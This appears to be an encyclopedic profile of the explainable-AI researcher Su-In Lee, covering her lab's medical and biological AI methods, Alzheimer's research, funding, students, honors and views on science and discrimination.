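MONET learned from 105,550 pairs of images and text from medical articles and textbooks, according to *Synthesized clinical notes enable training robust multimodal AI models*. One part of the model turns an image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for text. Training makes the two lists similar when the image and text belong together and different when they do not. A user can then enter a concept such as "blue-white veil" and measure how closely an image matches it, even though nobody has labeled that image.

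The review *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* reports that dermatologists confirmed MONET labels concepts accurately, and that MONET outperformed models trained on images people had labeled. An auditor can use these labels to check a large dataset for concepts that often accompany a diagnosis or a model's errors. However, MONET can only look for concepts that someone thinks to enter, so it does not replace the dermatologists' open-ended search.

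Lee's group is now also looking for concepts inside models. One tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, which breaks a neural network's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time, in the hope that each will correspond to something a person can understand. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, by Soham Gadgil, Chris Lin and Lee, combines several of them. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper for 2026. In *Where to Steer*, the same three researchers try to improve a language model's behavior by adjusting its internal activity, choosing which layer to adjust based on the input.

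### Alzheimer's disease and single cells

Explanation methods are harder to use in biology. In the abstract of her February 2026 talk at the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Center, Lee acknowledged that they "often struggle" with large biological datasets such as gene expression profiles.

Her slides describe two studies of Alzheimer's disease. In the first, published in *Nature Communications* in 2021, Nicasia Beebe-Wang and colleagues trained a model to predict Alzheimer's-related brain changes, such as the number of plaques, from gene expression in brains donated after death. They then estimated how much each gene contributed to the predictions. The results pointed to a previously unknown difference between men and women in the activity of microglia, the brain's immune cells.

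Janizek led the second study, which *Genome Biology* published in 2023. To make the results easier to interpret, his team grouped genes into pathways, sets of genes that work together, much as Lee had grouped yeast genes into modules. The model learns to compress a sample's gene expression into a score for each pathway and to reconstruct the original data from those scores. This training requires no diagnosis, so the model can also learn from unlabeled samples. The team used feature attribution twice, first to find the pathways that mattered most for the reconstruction and then the genes that mattered most for each pathway.

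The analysis pointed to mitochondrial complex I, a group of proteins that helps cells produce energy. The team proposed that it affects how well cells tolerate amyloid beta, the protein that forms plaques in Alzheimer's. Matt Kaeberlein's lab at the University of Washington tested the idea in tiny worms (*C. elegans*) engineered to produce amyloid beta. In her slides, Lee reports that the experiments supported it and calls complex I "a promising pharmacological avenue". An experiment on living animals is stronger evidence than an explanation alone. But worms that produce one human protein reproduce only part of the disease, so the result identifies a target for further research, not a treatment.

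Lee's group also changed what its models learn. Biologists often compare treated or diseased cells with a control group, measuring gene expression in each cell separately. The largest differences between cells may reflect cell type rather than the treatment, and an ordinary model that summarizes the data will mostly capture those differences.

ContrastiveVI, which Ethan Weinberger, Lin and Lee published in *Nature Methods* in 2023, describes each cell with two sets of variables, called shared and salient. The model fixes the salient variables at zero for control cells, so it has to reconstruct those cells from the shared variables alone. As a result, the shared variables capture variation found in both the control cells and the treated or diseased cells, and the salient variables capture variation found only in the treated or diseased cells.

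Lee's slides give an example with cancer cells treated with the drug idasanutlin. The shared variables separated the cells by type, while the salient variables separated them by whether the gene *TP53* was mutated. The method thus recovered a difference that biologists would expect, because idasanutlin works by activating the protein that *TP53* encodes. Lee has proposed using the method to compare brain tissue from people with and without Alzheimer's, where the answer is not known.

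The group has also applied explanation to aging. ENABL Age, which it published in 2023, estimates a person's biological age from models that predict the risk of death, and shows which risk factors raised or lowered the estimate.

The AIMS Lab now aims to develop "explainable agentic AI for Science" for autonomous scientific discovery. If AI agents propose many more targets like complex I, laboratory tests like those Kaeberlein's group ran could become the slowest step.

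### Lee's views on trust

When other researchers were trying to make medical models more accurate, Lee "just didn't want to do it," she told the Allen School in 2024. She agreed that accuracy was necessary but was more interested in why a model made a prediction. She singled out auditing among her research topics because it could address many of society's concerns about AI. She said that people tend to fear the unknown, but that her group's work had demonstrated that AI is knowable.

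In the same interview, Lee said that AI carries risks, which explainable AI and other complementary technologies can reduce. After the COVID-19 audit, she remained optimistic about AI for medical images. She expected researchers to find reliable ways to prevent shortcuts, though she said this would take more work. In the UW News interview, she advised the public that "we should not just blindly trust what AI is doing."

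Her audits support the claim that AI can be only partly understood. They revealed faults that accuracy scores did not show, but the skin study required the complete models, and the developers of some other prominent systems declined to provide theirs. How much outsiders can learn about a medical model therefore depends partly on what its developer will share.

In 2024, Lee and the cardiologist Eric Topol wrote an essay for *The Lancet*, "The clinical potential of counterfactual AI", which presented the idea behind the skin audit to a medical audience. In September 2025, Lee, Chanwoo Kim and Gadgil published a review in *Nature Reviews Bioengineering* arguing that transparency should be a key standard for medical AI. Kim told UW News that transparency includes openness about a model's data, training and testing, as well as explanations of its predictions.

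In the UW News interview, Lee's students discussed regulation. Kim said that regulators increasingly want developers to state what a system is for and to monitor it after release. Gadgil argued that many developers have little incentive to be transparent as long as their models do well on standard tests, and that regulation could change this. He also warned against relying on a chatbot's explanation of its own answer, which may sound plausible but be wrong.

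## Who has worked with Lee, and how has her work been recognized?

Kim and Gadgil belong to a group of about nine doctoral students. A chart in Lee's undated slides for the National Academies shows twelve, but two of them had already left and a third, Janizek, was leaving for Stanford. The chart divides the AIMS Lab's work into AI methods, basic biology and clinical medicine. The lab says some projects are purely about AI, while others combine it with biological or medical data. People often work in more than one area. Janizek, for example, worked on both the COVID-19 audit and the Alzheimer's study.

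Lee's funders have included the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the National Science Foundation and the American Cancer Society, according to her biography on the website of the TWIML AI podcast. One current grant, described in NIH's *XAI-TRUST* (2024), runs from April 2024 to March 2028 and paid $447,621 in its first year. If the other years are similar, the total will be about $1.8 million. The project has three aims:

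1. Explain medical-image models in terms of concepts that doctors use, and edit those concepts in images to see how the predictions change.
2. Find rigorous ways to compute SHAP values for transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, and to deal with correlated features.
3. Use the improved methods to audit other developers' medical AI and to improve it.

The project summary concedes some of the critics' points, including that even a linear model can be hard to understand if its features mean nothing to a person, and that the handling of correlated features still needs work. It also says regulators and doctors will need to see that explanation methods are useful in practice before adopting them.

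NIH also supports Lee's research on Alzheimer's disease and aging. For fiscal 2025, ScienceDex, a database of research awards, lists a grant of about $231,000 to study early faults in the brain's immune cells, using explainable AI and cells grown from stem cells. A second grant, of about $211,000, is for mapping the aged human brain. For fiscal 2026, the database lists Lee as NIH's main contact for a $1.3 million award to a University of Washington center on the biology of aging. That sum is for the whole award, not just her lab.

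### A route for MD-PhD students

In 2016 Gabriel Erion Barner, a student in the university's Medical Scientist Training Program, went to Lee's office hoping to do his doctorate in computer science with her. Students in the program earn a medical degree and a doctorate in a related field. The school had no procedure for admitting them, so "we created one," Lee told the Allen School.

Erion Barner enrolled the following year and in 2021 became the first student in the medical program to graduate with an Allen School degree. Janizek and DeGrave later sought Lee out as an adviser too. The X-ray audit they led is probably the best argument for the arrangement, because it needed people who could both train neural networks and recognize signs of disease in a chest X-ray.

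Erion Barner researched risk scores for situations where time or data are limited, according to his homepage. One result was CoAI (Cost-Aware AI), which uses Shapley values to decide which facts about an emergency patient are worth collecting first. He went on to a residency in emergency medicine at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, according to the University of Washington's *Gabe Erion Barner*. Janizek completed his doctorate in 2022 and went to Stanford for a residency in radiology. DeGrave was still a medical student in spring 2024.

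### Former students in industry

Lundberg finished his doctorate in 2019. He was working at Microsoft Research when he gave his interview to Podcast.__init__, and by 2025 he was at Microsoft AI. There he shared lead authorship of *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a study of medical diagnosis, with five others, including Marco Ribeiro, whose LIME had helped lead Lundberg to SHAP.

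The team built a benchmark from 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. A doctor or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to a diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case file supplies only the information requested. If the file has no result for a test, the model makes up a plausible one, because replying "not available" would hint that the test was the wrong one to order. A second language model grades the diagnosis, and the team adds up what the visits and tests would have cost.

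The team also built MAI-DxO, a system in which one language model plays five doctors who debate what to do next. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases and another chooses tests. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and a fifth checks the others' work for errors.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
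|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3 model alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3 | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, set for highest accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Most of the accuracy came from o3 itself. In its cheaper setting, the imaginary panel added about one percentage point but cut the cost by more than two-thirds.

*Science* published the research in October 2026. On the test's web page, *SDBench*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues list Lundberg fourth among 15 authors, the same position as in 2025. In the published study, the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases, as Lapid (2026) reported in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*. In the earlier version, it was four times as accurate. Both versions used simulations based on written records, which leave out much of what happens between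 a doctor and a patient.

The researchers scored the system on accuracy and cost, not on the quality of its explanations. Lundberg has thus taken up the problem of making medical AI more accurate, which Lee preferred to leave to others.

Covert also went into industry and is now at OpenAI, after a postdoc at Stanford with James Zou and Tatsunori Hashimoto, according to his homepage. His Stanford papers, listed in ML Anthology's *Covert, Ian Connick*, include one on improving models that handle both images and text and another on how much a single training example is worth to a model. The second is close to his work with Lee, but it assigns value to training examples, while SHAP assigns it to features.

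Hugh Chen, first author of the lab's reply to SHAP's critics, has also left the lab. His other publications there include a study of how to explain several models that run in series and, with Covert, a paper on algorithms for computing Shapley values.

### Teaching and collaborators

In 2022 Lee and Covert created and taught a course on explainable AI at the University of Washington, according to the AIMS Lab's *Latest News*. Covert still offers the materials on his homepage. Lee also directs the university's Computational Molecular Biology program, and she co-founded and co-chairs the Machine Learning in Computational Biology conference. She told the Allen School in 2025 that "it would be great for the field" if more computer science students took up computational biology.

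Lee's students Wei Qiu and Patrick Yu led the organization of the first AI Meets Biology of Aging meeting, held in May 2024.

Lee's outside collaborators have mostly supplied medical knowledge or laboratory work that a computer science group cannot provide alone. Roxana Daneshjou and Zhuo Ran Cai, dermatologists at Stanford, described the altered images in the skin cancer audit. Matt Kaeberlein, who studies the biology of aging, had the worms and laboratory needed to test the Lee lab's idea about Alzheimer's. Eric Topol contributed a physician's view to the *Lancet* essay on counterfactual AI. Kamila Naxerova of Massachusetts General Hospital and Harvard worked with Janizek on predicting how cancers respond to drugs.

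For her newer projects, Lee's slides list Jessica Young as her partner in research on what drives neurodegeneration, and Young and Suman Jayadev as her partners in research on what drives biological aging.

### Honors

Lee's first two major awards as a professor came before SHAP, when she was still working mainly on genes and cancer. Both are grants for early-career researchers, and their dates here come from the AIMS Lab's list of awards. In 2024, seven years after the SHAP paper, she received three honors within about two months.

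| Year | Honor | Awarded by | For |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | CAREER Award | National Science Foundation | Promise in both research and teaching |
| 2015 | Research Scholar | American Cancer Society | Independent cancer research |
| February 2024 | Innovator Award | International Society for Computational Biology (ISCB) | Combining AI with biomedicine, notably through SHAP |
| March 2024 | Fellow | American Institute for Medical and Biological Engineering (AIMBE) | AI principles and techniques that advance biomedical discovery and health |
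| April 2024 | Samsung Ho-Am Prize in Engineering | Ho-Am Foundation | Explainable AI, particularly SHAP |
| 2025 | Fellow | ISCB | Research of lasting impact and service to the field |

ISCB gives the Innovator Award each year to one mid-career scientist. In its citation, it credited SHAP and the algorithms that followed it with having "revolutionized the interpretability of machine learning models". Existing AIMBE members elect its fellows, whom AIMBE (2024) describes as the top two percent of medical and biological engineers.

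The Ho-Am Prize honors people of Korean heritage for achievements in science, the arts and public service. Earlier laureates include the mathematician June Huh and the film director Bong Joon-ho. Lee was the first woman to win the engineering prize in its 34-year history. Samsung, which supports the prize, had already given her a student paper prize in 2000 and later a fellowship.

Some of the praise goes beyond the research record. The Ho-Am citation, as her lab quotes it, credits Lee with having "pioneered the field of explainable artificial intelligence", but the 2017 paper unified explanation methods that already existed. Trey Ideker, a professor at the University of California San Diego, told the Allen School that "essentially the entire field" uses SHAP, both in computational biology and in all of computer science. That can't be literally true, though few methods in either field have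 as many citations.

The 2025 ISCB fellowship is the most recent honor in Lee's current biography from the AIMS Lab.

### Lee on scientific work

Lee used two of her award speeches to advise young scientists. Accepting the Ho-Am Prize, she said that a great scientist must also be a good "politician", according to KAIST's *Alumna Su-In Lee (Professor, University of Washington), First Female Recipient*. She meant that modern science is a team effort, so a scientist has to raise money, recruit good people and promote the results. Later that year she told Asia Business Daily that she had seen many students and professors neglect human relationships, which hurt them in the long term. She thought Korean scholars understood the value of working across disciplines but did it less often than Americans, whose funding agencies give more money to such projects.

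In both speeches she also warned against treating publication as the purpose of research. "The goal is not to publish your papers in Nature or NeurIPS," she said in the AIMS Lab's *My Reflections on the ISCB Innovator Award*. The goal, in her view, is to extend human knowledge and ability and so improve the world. Her lab's news page consists largely of papers accepted by journals and conferences like those two. She also said that results follow when people pursue the right aims, so this does not quite contradict her advice. But the advice is easier to follow with a permanent position, and graduate students need publications to get a job.

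In the interview with Asia Business Daily, Lee spoke more personally about discrimination. She said that women had made up about 10 percent of the people around her since high school, and that they make up fewer than 20 percent of professors in her field. Male colleagues have told her that she got her job because she is a woman, although she described hiring at American universities as rigorous and based on performance. When something like this happens, she asks directly, "Is my being a woman a problem for you?" She believes that women in senior positions should be visible and outspoken so that younger women have role models.

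Lee called affirmative action a very important policy and did not want to abolish it immediately, but she said that it feeds the suspicion that women are chosen for their sex. She argued that the real solution is a culture that looks at the person. She blamed the small number of women in science and engineering on social pressure and family expectations, and dismissed as nonsense the idea that biology suits women to particular fields.

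She also criticized the Korean government for cutting its research budget, a decision it later reversed. She called such cuts "extremely short-sighted" and said they had shocked her. Friends who were professors in Korea had taken on fewer graduate students or stopped projects, and some had paid their researchers with their own money. She warned that even one such episode could do serious damage while the United States and China were speeding up their own research.
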